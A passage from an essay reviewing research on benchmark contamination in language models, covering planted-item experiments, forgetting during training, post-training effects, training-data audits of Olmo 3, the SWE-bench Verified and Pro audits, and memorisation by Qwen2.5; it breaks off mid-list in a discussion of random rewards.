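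The objection implies that rising scores are poor evidence that models are still improving, though they may be. Researchers can partly get round this by writing new questions. Patel mentioned that the company Scale had done so for a school mathematics benchmark, and that some models had overfitted badly while the leading ones did as well as before. New questions solve the problem of leaked answers but don't address Chollet's complaint, because models can still answer questions of a familiar kind with a stored method.

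A better reply is that people can see progress without looking at benchmarks. Programmers pay for coding agents and use them. In November 2026, Aaronson (2026) reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the mathematician Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic's models to prove a general form of Riemann's 1859 conjecture. The proof is 17.4 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. The title mocks "stochastic parrots", a phrase from 2021 that dismisses language models as machines for repeating likely strings of words.

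No training set contained a proof for the models to repeat. Nor did anyone choose the problem because it had turned out to suit AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warnings about AI, as saying that people had named this problem in advance, more often than any other, as the sign to watch for. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing sceptic, objects in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026) that Alpöge guided the work for months and that current AI could not have done it alone. That affects how much credit the models deserve, but because Alpöge had no proof to give them, it doesn't suggest that they remembered one.

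But mathematics with a proof checker meets both of Chollet's conditions. Yudkowsky, who is far more alarmed than Chollet, draws the line in almost the same place and expects the methods to carry over to "anything you can definitely test". So the reply answers the circularity objection for work that people can check, but does little to answer it for other work, where people still depend on benchmark scores and general impressions. Yudkowsky adds that people can test whether AI is getting better at building AI. If he is right, progress in checkable fields might spread to other fields.

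### What the two sides predict

Both sides think models will do work that is stable, well documented and easy to check, so their dispute doesn't change what anyone should expect for such work. The sceptics' view may also be impossible to disprove. Patel complained that when models do deal with novelty, "then you just call it interpolation", and Chollet had explained the translation of a rare language by assuming that the training data held a suitable template. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) describes a fellow researcher saying, less than a week after the Riemann news, that AI can't be creative because it has never come up with a question as good as Riemann's.

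Chollet is less open to this charge than most, because he said beforehand what would impress him and was impressed when it happened. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the gap between AI and people as "definitionally a moving target", with new tests introduced as AI masters the old ones. But Chollet says the process will end, and human-level AI will have arrived, when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for machines. As of March 2026, people could still devise such tasks.

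Amodei and Chollet would expect different results from a model just after its task changes. Suppose a tax authority rewrites its rules and an accountant gives the new text to a model that trained on the old ones. Amodei would expect the model to read the new rules and mostly be able to do the work. Chollet would expect it to keep falling back on the old patterns, at least where the new rules call for a new method and not just new numbers. Douglas could agree with Chollet about this and still think it unimportant, because the developer can retrain the model. Douglas and Chollet disagree about the cost of retraining, which a test of the model wouldn't settle.

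The pattern of errors should differ too. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a 2024 post, reports Douglas and Bricken's suggestion that models fail at long tasks only because small chances of error at each step add up. If that is the only cause, errors should increase with the length of a task, even a familiar one. If Chollet is right, models should do badly on short, unfamiliar tasks and well on long, familiar ones. The post's author thought models' failure at simple block-stacking puzzles with disguised wording was the strongest evidence for a lasting limit. Four months later, OpenAI's o1-preview did much better on those puzzles, and the author moved significantly towards thinking that language models can reason in general.

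The two sides also disagree about where progress will turn up next. Chollet and colleagues expect automation to follow investment and come first to the fields where it is profitable, because collecting a field's knowledge and building ways to check answers both cost money. Amodei expects broad training to improve models even at tasks nobody trained them for. Comparing these predictions may be the best of these tests, because it doesn't require anyone to decide whether a particular problem is new. Somebody could pick work that no company is paying to cover, such as mediating between quarrelling neighbours, and see whether models improve at it nearly as fast as they do at programming. Mediation has no automatic check, so experienced mediators would have to compare advice from older and newer models without knowing which was which.

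## Controlled experiments on leaked test items and model scale

The argument that score inflation shrinks as models improve relies on a formula that assumes the model gets every leaked problem right. But a test question that appears once among billions of words may have no effect, while one that appears a hundred times may effectively give the model the answer. Researchers measure this effect by adding test questions to the training data. They then compare the model's accuracy on those questions with its accuracy on similar questions they held back, or with the accuracy of a second model trained without the leaked questions.

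The same leak of test items raises a model's score more when the model has more parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what it learns), and less when it trains on more clean text. Developers usually increase both, and the results are then mixed.

### More parameters, same text

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, trained models with 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters on educational web pages. They took test questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks and removed near-duplicates. They held back 10,000 questions and scattered the rest through the training text, with each appearing 4, 12, 32 or 144 times. When they trained every model on the same 7 billion tokens, four copies of a question raised accuracy by 5 percentage points in the smallest model and 20 in the largest.

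The larger model also gained more from leaked test items in a study of translation. Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, planted 1, 10 or 100 copies of test sentences with their translations in the training text of two models, which had 1 billion and 8 billion parameters and were trained on the same 325 billion tokens. The researchers scored translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The leak raised scores by up to about 9 points for the smaller model and up to 30 for the larger one, whose average gain was 2.5 times as large. Very little of this gain came from better translation, since it was up to 26 points smaller on the following year's test, which had not leaked.

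The same study found that a leak had no measurable effect in languages that were almost absent from the rest of the training text. Apparently a model has to know a language a little before it can memorise translations into it. This counts against the idea that more capable models will memorise less.

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, planting passages, biographies and test questions up to 256 times each. The larger model memorised more at every number of copies. In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy raised accuracy on the planted questions from three benchmarks. Accuracy on other questions from the same benchmarks mostly stayed the same, and on one benchmark it fell. When the researchers planted questions from that benchmark in multiple-choice form and then asked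 them as fill-in-the-blank questions, accuracy fell as the number of copies rose.

In all these comparisons, the larger model is trained on no more text than the smaller one, whereas developers usually train larger models on more. A common rule of thumb, named after DeepMind's Chinchilla model, is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. By that rule, Kocyigit and colleagues trained their small model on about 16 times as much text as it needed and their large model on about twice as much.

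### More text, same leak

Training on more text can remove the detectable benefit of leaked test questions. When Bordt and colleagues trained their smallest model on twice the Chinchilla amount of text, 12 copies of a question raised accuracy by 18 points. At 15 times the Chinchilla amount, they could no longer detect any effect. Wei and colleagues found that a larger model, with 8 billion parameters, also memorised less from a given number of copies when trained on 500 billion tokens than when trained on 100 billion.

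Training on more text weakens the effect of a leak because the leaked questions make up a smaller share of the text and because the model gradually forgets them as it reads other things. To isolate the forgetting, Bordt and colleagues planted all the questions in one early stretch of training and then continued with clean text. After one more Chinchilla amount of text, the leak still helped at every number of copies. After five, the model did no better on questions it had seen 144 times than on questions it had never seen. The forgetting stopped partway when the researchers kept repeating the same 100 million tokens instead of adding new text.

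Part of the cause is a routine setting called weight decay, which shrinks all the parameters slightly at every training step. If γᵢ is the learning rate at step *i* (how far each step moves the parameters) and λ is the weight decay, then by step *t* whatever the model learned at step *s* keeps only this fraction of its direct contribution:

(1 − γₛ₊₁λ)(1 − γₛ₊₂λ) … (1 − γₜλ).

With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, for example, half of the contribution is gone after about 23,000 steps and 95% after 100,000. Models in the experiments forgot faster than this, so Bordt and colleagues use the formula to estimate the minimum that larger models have forgotten, without training them.

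They also tested forgetting directly on OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They trained a partly trained version on four copies of each question from four benchmarks, and its accuracy rose by 17 points on average. They then resumed ordinary training. After 13% of the remaining training time, 87% of the gain had disappeared. Accuracy was back to normal on two benchmarks and still about 2 points too high on the other two.

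This is good evidence that leaks fade, but it does not show that they are harmless in practice, mainly because of timing. In the forgetting experiments, a long stretch of clean text follows the leak, whereas developers normally shuffle their data, so copies of a popular test question will turn up throughout training. Both Bordt and colleagues and Kocyigit and colleagues found that copies spread evenly through training had the most lasting effect. In one translation test, 100 copies planted together early produced a spike of about 70 BLEU points, which shrank to about 40 over the next 100,000 steps, while evenly spread copies produced no spike but left a larger effect at the end. Wei and colleagues got a somewhat different result, in which copies in the last quarter of training were memorised best, but all three groups agree that early copies fade most.

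Model size also affects forgetting. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo model needed 5.9 times as much text to forget as a version with about 1 billion parameters, which is also the ratio of their sizes. If forgetting keeps scaling this way, Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model would need five times the Chinchilla amount of 20 tokens per parameter, or about 40 trillion tokens, to forget something that appeared 144 times in its training data. Meta trained the Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, which is over ten times the Chinchilla amount for the 70-billion-parameter version but less than twice the amount for the largest one.

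Using the weight decay estimate, Bordt and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, that Llama 3 405B has probably forgotten the first 10% of its training data. It may not have forgotten the other 90%. They also cite Meta's own estimate that contamination might have added up to 8 points to Llama 3's score on one benchmark and 14 on another. Large training runs don't always erase leaks, since *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that one recent model can recite 96% of the problems in a well-known programming benchmark, with their solutions.

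### When both increase

Bordt and colleagues also trained models of four sizes, each on the amount of text set by the Chinchilla scaling rule, so larger models got more text. The table gives their accuracy on questions absent from their training text and on questions that had leaked into it.

| Parameters | Unseen | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 80.7% | 96.5% |
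| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 89.2% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 93.0% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 91.9% | 95.4% |

Bordt and colleagues see no clear trend in inflation as models grow, but the pattern differs between heavily and lightly leaked questions. With 144 copies, every model gets nearly all the leaked questions right, so inflation falls from 54 points to 43 as accuracy on unseen questions improves. This is what the formula predicts. With four copies, inflation rises from 6 points to 16 and then levels off. The smallest model gets right about 10% of the questions it would otherwise have got wrong, and the largest about 32%. Inflation therefore shrinks as models improve if the questions are ones that a model of any size would memorise, but when questions leak only a few times, a larger model can be better at the task and still have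 a more inflated score.

In *The Contamination Paradox*, Schaeffer, Liu and colleagues (2025) try to explain why a leak has a large effect in some experiments and a negligible one in others. They argue that memorisation depends on a model's capacity (its number of parameters) and its incentive (how much of its total training error it can remove by memorising the test). If the test makes up one part in a million of the training text, memorising it barely reduces the total error. They treat the leaked share of the text as a dose and the rise in the benchmark score as the response, which also depends on the size of the model.

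Suppose a benchmark contains half a million tokens and four copies of it leak into the training data. For a model with 1 billion parameters, trained on the Chinchilla-optimal 20 billion tokens, the leaked copies make up 0.01% of the training data. A model ten times larger trains on 200 billion tokens, so their share falls to 0.001%. The larger model also has ten times the capacity, and it isn't obvious whether the greater capacity or the smaller share will matter more.

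But this assumes that the number of copies stays at four. If developers get their extra text from the same websites, they may pick up ten times as many copies, as Spiesberger and colleagues would expect. The copies would then still make up 0.01% of the training text while the model's capacity grows, so the leak should have a larger effect than before. Dilution works in these experiments because the researchers control how many copies go in, whereas a developer has to find the copies and remove them.

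### Solutions the model has to write out

A model needs only a slight preference for the right option to answer a multiple-choice question correctly, but mathematics benchmarks usually ask it to write a solution, which may run to hundreds of tokens. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested whether leaks work the same way on such benchmarks, using MATH, which has 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. They trained models in five sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters, on 20 tokens per parameter, with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test in the training data.

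With ten copies or fewer, the models solved hardly any problems, but at around 100 copies their scores jumped almost to the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, no model solved more than 0.04% of them, so the gains were pure recall. However, the models without a leak couldn't solve the problems either, so there was little ability for the leaked solutions to build on. The dose was also very large, since a hundred copies of MATH come to about 140 million tokens, roughly 2% of the largest model's training data and a fifth of the smallest's.

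A single copy had no visible effect on the scores, but it did affect how well the models predicted the text of the solutions. To put a value on this, Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a scaling law to the prediction error *L*:

*L* = *E* + *K* · *C*^(−α),

where *C* is the amount of computation used in training and the other terms are constants estimated separately for each number of copies. As *C* grows, the last term shrinks towards zero and leaves *E*, the error that no amount of computation would remove. Without a leak, they estimated *E* at 3.594. Almost every model that had seen even one copy of the test had a lower error than that. By this calculation, one copy was worth more than an infinite amount of computation.

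This estimate should not be taken literally. An error of 3.594 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 3%. Models that can solve competition problems must predict the solutions far better than that, and leaks are unlikely to explain this for all of them. The estimate comes from five very small models trained mostly on ordinary web pages, and probably describes only what such models could learn from such pages. The finding that one copy leaves a trace still holds, though the trace is too faint for a small model to write out the solution.

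Reciting a long solution is difficult because one wrong token can throw off everything after it. If each token has a 99% chance of matching the memorised text, the model will reproduce 37% of solutions that are 100 tokens long and 0.004% of those that are 1,000 tokens long. But recall also gets easier as a solution goes on, because the text so far increasingly identifies which solution it is. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the error at token *t* roughly follows *b* + *a* · *t*^(−*k*). Adding this up over *T* tokens gives the chance of reproducing the whole solution:

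*P*(*T*) ≈ exp[−*b*(*T* − 1) − *a*(*T*^(1−*k*) − 1)/(1 − *k*)].

If *b* is clearly above zero, the chance falls exponentially with length, and the model can't recite long solutions. If *b* is close to zero and *k* is at most 1, the chance falls more slowly but still approaches zero. If *b* is close to zero and *k* is above 1, the chance levels off, and the model can recite solutions of any length. The models reached this last stage only after many copies.

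Raising the temperature could easily erase the models' gains from leaked test items. Temperature controls how often a model picks something other than the most likely next token, which it never does at zero. Scores held up until the temperature reached about 0.56. At a temperature of 1, models that had seen 1,000 copies scored about 40 times lower than at zero, no better than models without a leak. With ten copies or fewer, the same change only halved the already tiny scores. Accuracy fell more on longer solutions. After 316 copies, the change cut the largest model's accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400.

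Schaeffer and colleagues call high temperature a "truth serum" for this reason. Raising the temperature might be a useful check, since anyone who can set it can try this without seeing the training data. But it would catch only models that recite whole solutions, because a model that has memorised the final answer, or a method it can carry out in its own words, doesn't have to follow one exact sequence of tokens.

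Extra clean text diluted the leak here too. It reduced the error on MATH for models without a leak and increased it for models with a heavy one. The increase began at 32 copies of the leaked items for the 34-million-parameter model and at one copy for the 93-million-parameter model. This difference may not mean that larger models forget more easily, because at the same number of tokens per parameter (20 and up), the larger model also trained on nearly three times as much text, so each copy made up a smaller share of it.

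### What post-training brings back

Nearly all the models people use have gone through post-training, which Bordt and colleagues left out of their experiments. Schaeffer and colleagues tested its effect by fine-tuning their models on MATH's official training problems, which are separate from the test. This reduced test error for models that had seen fewer than ten copies of the test, but increased it for models that had seen more. The second group was still improving at mathematics, as its error on altered problems fell in most cases, but it was also losing the solutions it had memorised. A drop in score after fine-tuning may therefore mean that the model is relying less on leaked test items.

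In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) studied lighter leaks in larger models. They took four released models from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.5 billion to 4 billion parameters, and trained them on another 25 billion tokens. For one version of each model, they put five copies of two tests, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and MBPP (programming problems), in the first 2 billion tokens. Scores jumped, then fell back as training continued. By the end, the versions with and without the leak scored almost the same, and the leak's effect appeared to have gone.

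The leak's effect on scores came back after post-training, although the post-training data contained no test questions. The researchers tried supervised fine-tuning and a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, in which the model writes 16 answers to each question and earns rewards for good ones. In nearly every case, the model with the leak scored more than 2 points higher than the one without it, and in one case about 4 points higher. So a leak that no longer affects a model's scores can affect them again after more training. Nobody has tried this with Bordt and colleagues' model, so it isn't known whether the effect of its 144 forgotten copies would return too.

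Kocyigit and Yildirim also tested the models on GSM-Plus and HumanEval, which had not leaked. After supervised fine-tuning, the leak gave almost no advantage on these tests. After reinforcement learning, it gave a real advantage, but a smaller one than on the leaked tests. In mathematics, as models got larger, the gains from supervised fine-tuning became more specific to the leaked test, while those from reinforcement learning became less so.

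If this holds up, it would support Patel's original argument and Amodei's hope that training by reward will generalise, because it would mean that a larger model learns skills from leaked problems that it can use elsewhere. The evidence is thin, though, because there were only two model sizes in each family and the error bars leave out variation between training runs. GSM-Plus consists of altered GSM8K problems, so some of the gain there could come from remembering the originals. The HumanEval result is more convincing, since its programming problems come from a separate benchmark.

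### How far these models are from those in use

The largest models trained from scratch for these experiments have 8 billion parameters. Llama 3 405B, released in 2024, has about 50 times as many. It has over a thousand times as many parameters as the largest model in the MATH study and was trained on about 2,000 times as much text, so its training took more than 2 million times as much computation. Bordt and colleagues say their results need checking above 7 billion parameters. Schaeffer and colleagues warn that in the most advanced models, leaks would interact with real reasoning in ways their experiments can't show.

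*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) used a different method to test larger models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B, which have 7 billion and 31 billion parameters. Singh added adapters, small sets of extra parameters that can be trained while the original model stays fixed. The test had 2,048 programming tasks, each with four possible values for one setting. An invented registry determined the correct value, so a model could not work it out by reasoning. One adapter learned the answers for half of the tasks, seeing each record 32 times, and a second adapter learned the other half. Singh could then compare accuracy on the same task with and without the leak.

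Without the leak, accuracy was 25%, as expected from guessing. The leak added 3.2 points for Mistral and 10.7 for Gemma on database queries, but 7.2 for Mistral and 4.3 for Gemma on Python programming tasks. LeakScale therefore provides little evidence about the effect of model scale. The two models come from different companies, and Singh used different temperatures and adapter strengths for them. The design also removes the main reason to expect less inflation in a better model, which is that it could have solved the problem anyway.

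The leak still raised scores by 3.2 to 10.3 points when Singh reworded the tasks, and by 2.8 to 5.6 points when Singh renamed everything in the underlying data. In the MATH study, by contrast, rewording a problem eliminated the gain, and Wei and colleagues found that their models couldn't answer questions they had seen only in paraphrase. Bordt and colleagues planted exact copies partly because they suspected that their models were too weak to benefit from anything else. They cite earlier work in which a version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters gained more than 20 points from reworded test questions. Experiments on small models may therefore miss much of the benefit a larger model can get from a leak, and a developer who removes only exact copies from the training text may leave in most of the copies that help the model.

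## What audits of training data and released models found

In the planted-item experiments, researchers knew which test questions had leaked because they had added them to the training text. For released models, researchers have to find the leaks afterwards, most directly by searching the training data. Most developers keep that data secret, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes it for its Olmo models. Spiesberger and colleagues could therefore search Olmo 3's training data for duplicates of four benchmarks: CodeForces (competition programming problems), MBPP (short Python tasks), MuSR (murder mysteries with two suspects) and ZebraLogic (logic grid puzzles).

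### Duplicates in Olmo 3's data

The researchers searched all of the post-training data and a random 1% of the data from earlier training, about 260 gigabytes in total. A separate model converted each passage and test problem into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. For every problem in the two programming benchmarks, the researchers took passages from the closest 0.1% of each dataset and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash check 100 of them for semantic duplicates of the problem. A stronger Gemini model then rechecked the pairs that Flash had flagged.

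By this method, 76% of the CodeForces problems and every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate, while MuSR had none. ZebraLogic had few semantic duplicates, but the researchers found exact copies of at least 49.5% of its test puzzles in the reinforcement learning data. The Olmo team had reported that the ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage, and Spiesberger and colleagues think the leak probably caused the rise. The Olmo team has since fixed the error.

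The Olmo team had filtered test problems out of its training data, as most developers do. But the usual filters look for shared strings, such as 13 consecutive words that also appear in a test problem, so they miss reworded problems. The researchers ran published filters over the duplicates they had found. The best one, OpenAI's filter for GPT-4, caught 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates. All the filters together caught 11% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones.

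Spiesberger and colleagues call their figures lower bounds, because they searched only part of the data and because the first judge missed 30% of the CodeForces passages that posed a broader version of the test problem. However, a problem counts as contaminated after a single hit, so even a low rate of false positives can greatly inflate the figures. On hand-labelled pairs, the first judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates. An error rate of only 1.4% would be enough to flag 76% of problems after 100 checks each, even if none of them had a duplicate. The second judge presumably removed many of these errors, but the 76% figure is still less certain than it looks. The single closest passage was a duplicate for 28% of the CodeForces problems, which occasional errors can't explain, so that figure is fairly safe. The MBPP result is much more reliable, since the closest passage was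 a duplicate for about 90% of the problems.

MBPP's problems are also ordinary. One asks for a function that flattens a nested list, which many programmers have written without having heard of MBPP. Spiesberger and colleagues estimate that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP problem. With 257 problems in the test set, that would come to a tenth of all the examples if no example duplicated more than one problem. Removing that much would also remove a good deal of what makes the model useful to programmers. This helps the defenders of memorisation, because a user who wants a short Python function will usually want one that the model has been trained on many times. In the notation used earlier, *c* is high for this benchmark, and *d*, the share of users' tasks that the model has in effect already seen, must also be high for this kind of work.

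### Training on half of each benchmark

To measure how duplicates affect scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split three of the benchmarks in half and gave Olmo 3 extra training on duplicates of one half, with worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model. They made the semantic duplicates themselves, for example by generating new MuSR stories from the same underlying clues. They tested the model on the original problems from both halves and on a related benchmark, which should also improve if the model has learned something general. The related benchmarks were TrueDetective (detective stories) for MuSR, ARC-Challenge (school science questions, unconnected with Chollet's ARC) for ZebraLogic, and HumanEval (programming) for MBPP. The table gives a range where they tried several kinds of semantic duplicate.

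| Benchmark and extra training | Seen half | Unseen half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, none | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| MuSR, exact duplicates | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| MuSR, semantic duplicates | 85.7–87.5% | 86.0–87.9% | 28.3–29.8% |
| ZebraLogic, none | – | 36.9% | 50.1% |
| ZebraLogic, exact duplicates | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates | 28.0–39.2% | 28.4–36.8% | 49.3–50.7% |
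| MBPP, none | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| MBPP, exact duplicates | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

On MuSR, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves of the benchmark, whichever kind of duplicate the model had trained on. The gain on the unseen half can't be recall, because the model had seen no duplicates of those puzzles. It had practised on 125 other murder mysteries with a good teacher's solutions. A researcher who held back half of the benchmark to check for contamination would have missed it, because that half improved just as much.

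Spiesberger and colleagues also trained the model on the passages in Olmo's data that were closest to the test problems without being duplicates. This barely changed the MuSR and MBPP scores and lowered the ZebraLogic score to 22.9%. They conclude that similar subject matter is not enough to produce the gains. The comparison is weak for MuSR because Olmo's data contains nothing like a MuSR mystery.

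The ZebraLogic results are hard to interpret. The semantic duplicates hardly helped, and the most heavily altered ones lowered accuracy by more than 8 points, perhaps because the puzzles and their solutions differed too much from the originals. About half of the "unseen" puzzles were already in Olmo's training data.

On MBPP, training on exact duplicates raised accuracy by 17 points on the seen half and 2 on the unseen half, but lowered the HumanEval score, as one would expect if the model had mainly learned particular solutions. Semantic duplicates, which reworded each task and solved it differently, added 9 points on the seen half, 7 on the unseen half and almost 12 on HumanEval. The samples are small, and the 7-point gain is only about one and a half standard errors. But if the pattern is real, training on varied versions of one benchmark's tasks made the model better at programming in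 general, which is close to what Amodei expects from broad training.

It also doesn't fit the paper's title, since shallow gains would stop at the benchmark itself. The other results support the title only if the related benchmarks are good tests of whether gains carry over. Olmo 3 scores 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing gives about 24%, so the model could improve a lot at murder mysteries and still score near chance on these. ARC-Challenge tests science, not logic puzzles. HumanEval is the only related benchmark that tests the same skill at a suitable level, and semantic duplicates raised its score. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge that their controls are imperfect, and recommend that developers report each score alongside a related benchmark on which the model does well above chance. The experiment shows clearly that practice on some of a benchmark's questions helps with others,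 but it gives much weaker evidence that the practice is useless elsewhere.

### A realistic dose

Half a benchmark is a lot to train on, so Spiesberger and colleagues also tried to imitate the rate of duplication they had found in Olmo's data. They trained three models that had not been post-trained, Olmo-3-7B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, on 10,000 ordinary post-training examples each. In a second version, they replaced 500 of the examples with semantic duplicates of MuSR puzzles, four for each of the 125 puzzles in the seen half. In a third, they used exact copies instead. The models went through the examples ten times.

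| Model | Gain on seen half | Gain on unseen half |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 16.9 points | 11.4 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.2 points | 9.9 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 15.3 points | 11.4 points |

These are the differences between the model trained on semantic duplicates and the one trained only on ordinary examples. For Olmo, part of the difference comes from the model without duplicates getting worse. The two were level on the unseen puzzles halfway through training, but then the model without duplicates fell from 57.4% to 51.0%. If it had stayed at 57.4%, the gain on the unseen half would have been about 5 points. The results for the two Qwen models don't have this problem.

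Between two thirds and three quarters of the gain on the duplicated puzzles also appeared on puzzles with no duplicates. Only the remaining 3 to 6 points could have come from training on a version of the same puzzle. For the two Qwen models, exact copies helped about as much as semantic duplicates on the unseen half, which again suggests that most of the benefit came from training on that type of puzzle. By contrast, in planted-item experiments on smaller models, rewording a question often removed the benefit completely.

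The amount of duplication in the experiment is realistic only in a limited sense. The rate of 4 in 10,000 comes from MBPP, whose short Python tasks are among the most common in programming, whereas the rate for MuSR in Olmo's data was zero. And because the researchers duplicated 125 puzzles at that rate at once, murder mysteries made up 5% of the training examples. So the experiment shows what would happen to a benchmark like MuSR if its puzzles were as common in training data as short Python tasks are. This may well happen to a popular benchmark, since developers now generate a lot of practice material with other models.

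The results also depend on one developer's data and, at least in the half-benchmark experiments, on training a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. Spiesberger and colleagues point out that it would be unfair to conclude Olmo is unusually contaminated, since they could find these duplicates only because its makers were open about the data.

### SWE-bench Verified and its replacement

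Even if the training data is secret, an auditor can test whether a model has memorised things it could not have worked out. OpenAI did this in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), an audit that led it to drop the benchmark. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a request and the code from before the request was handled, and must write a change that passes hidden tests. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark explained the slow progress.

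OpenAI picked the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. The engineers found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them. The most common fault, in 35.5% of the problems, was that the tests required details the description didn't specify. For example, one problem's tests call a new function by a name that the description never mentions, so a correct solution that names the function differently fails. In another 18.8%, the tests check for features that the description leaves out. The faulty problems number about 82, or 16% of the benchmark. If they are impossible to solve without inside knowledge, a model that solved everything else would score about 84%, so the best models were already close to the limit.

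GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter name that the request does not give. In its chain of thought, the model recalled that Django, a popular toolkit for building websites, had introduced a parameter with that name around version 4.1, and wrote that hidden tests would check for the new behaviour. If memory explains all 31 solutions, it added 6 points to the model's score.

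OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every problem, over up to 15 turns, to see what they could recall. GPT-5.2 reproduced a fix after seeing a few words of the request. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function that a fix had changed and quoted a programmer's comment from it word for word. Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a request and the exact change when given only the problem's ID. These are the most striking cases, and OpenAI didn't publish how many of the 500 problems each model could recall. The cases show that every model tested had seen some of the benchmark, but not how much this raised its score.

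Some of what the models remembered is knowledge that a good programmer would want. Django's current code contains the fixes, and a model that has read it knows how Django works, which helps people who use Django at work. However, the benchmark was meant to measure whether a model can repair code it doesn't already know, and its faulty tests favoured models that remembered the fixes. Leaks would normally help a better model less, but here they mattered most on problems that skill alone could not solve.

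SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended instead, also had some contamination, but far less, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word. By July 2026, when the company published *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score on the 731 public problems had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A review by AI agents under human supervision found that 27.4% of the problems were broken, and a separate review by engineers put the figure at 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation less than five months after making it.

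On that estimate, only about 70% of the problems work properly, yet a model passed 80%, so it must have passed broken problems that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Some of these have tests so lenient that an incomplete solution can pass, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the problems. On others, the model may have guessed or remembered the unstated requirements. OpenAI doesn't say how much contamination contributed this time. It withdrew its recommendation because of the faults, which made the benchmark misleading even without leaks.

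Both audits show that a score near 80% could come from several mixtures of skill, memory and bad tests, but neither suggests that the models had stopped improving at programming. The research group Epoch AI still runs SWE-bench Verified but now labels it "Flawed" on its website.

### Random rewards and Qwen2.5

Contamination can also mislead researchers about training methods. In 2025, several groups reported that reinforcement learning improved the performance of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models in mathematics even when the rewards were wrong or random. Normally, the model receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Random rewards don't depend on the answer, so they give the model no information about which answers are right. The same training did little for Meta's Llama models.

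One explanation was that Qwen is good enough at mathematics to benefit from almost any training. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that it had memorised the tests. They gave models only the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem exactly in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer in 53.6%. For a Llama model of similar size, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%.

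On LiveMathBench, whose problems were published after Qwen was released, Qwen completed none of the problems and got 2% of the answers right. Similarly, when given the first 60% of each problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition, it completed 20% of those from 2024 and none from 2025. These comparisons matter because a model can sometimes guess the end of a problem without having memorised it. When given the first 80% of each LiveMathBench problem, Qwen and Llama each completed 5% of the problems word for word.

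*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* tested six models for memorisation of 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. The models had to restore either a missing word in each question or a missing wrong answer. The paper counted 72.5% of the questions as memorised on average, mostly because the models restored the missing word. But a model could complete "the boiling ___ of water" without having seen the sentence before, and the test included no new questions for comparison. The paper also estimated that contamination had added about 4 points to MMLU scores, but this figure was calculated rather than measured, by multiplying accuracy by the share of questions found online and by a fixed factor of 0.4.

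After showing that Qwen had memorised MATH-500, Wu and colleagues repeated the random-reward experiment on problems that could not have been in its earlier training data. They wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems of any length and trained the model on problems with 5 or 10 steps. Performance improved steadily with correct rewards, showed at most small and unstable gains with random rewards, and quickly collapsed with reversed rewards.

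They also suggest how random rewards could bring out a memorised answer. GRPO, the form of reinforcement learning they used, limits how far one round of training can move the probability of each token. Let *r* be the token's new probability divided by its old one. With the usual limit of 20%, random rewards push the token, on average, by

- +*μ* if *r* < 0.8,
- 0 if 0.8 ≤ *r* ≤ 1.2,
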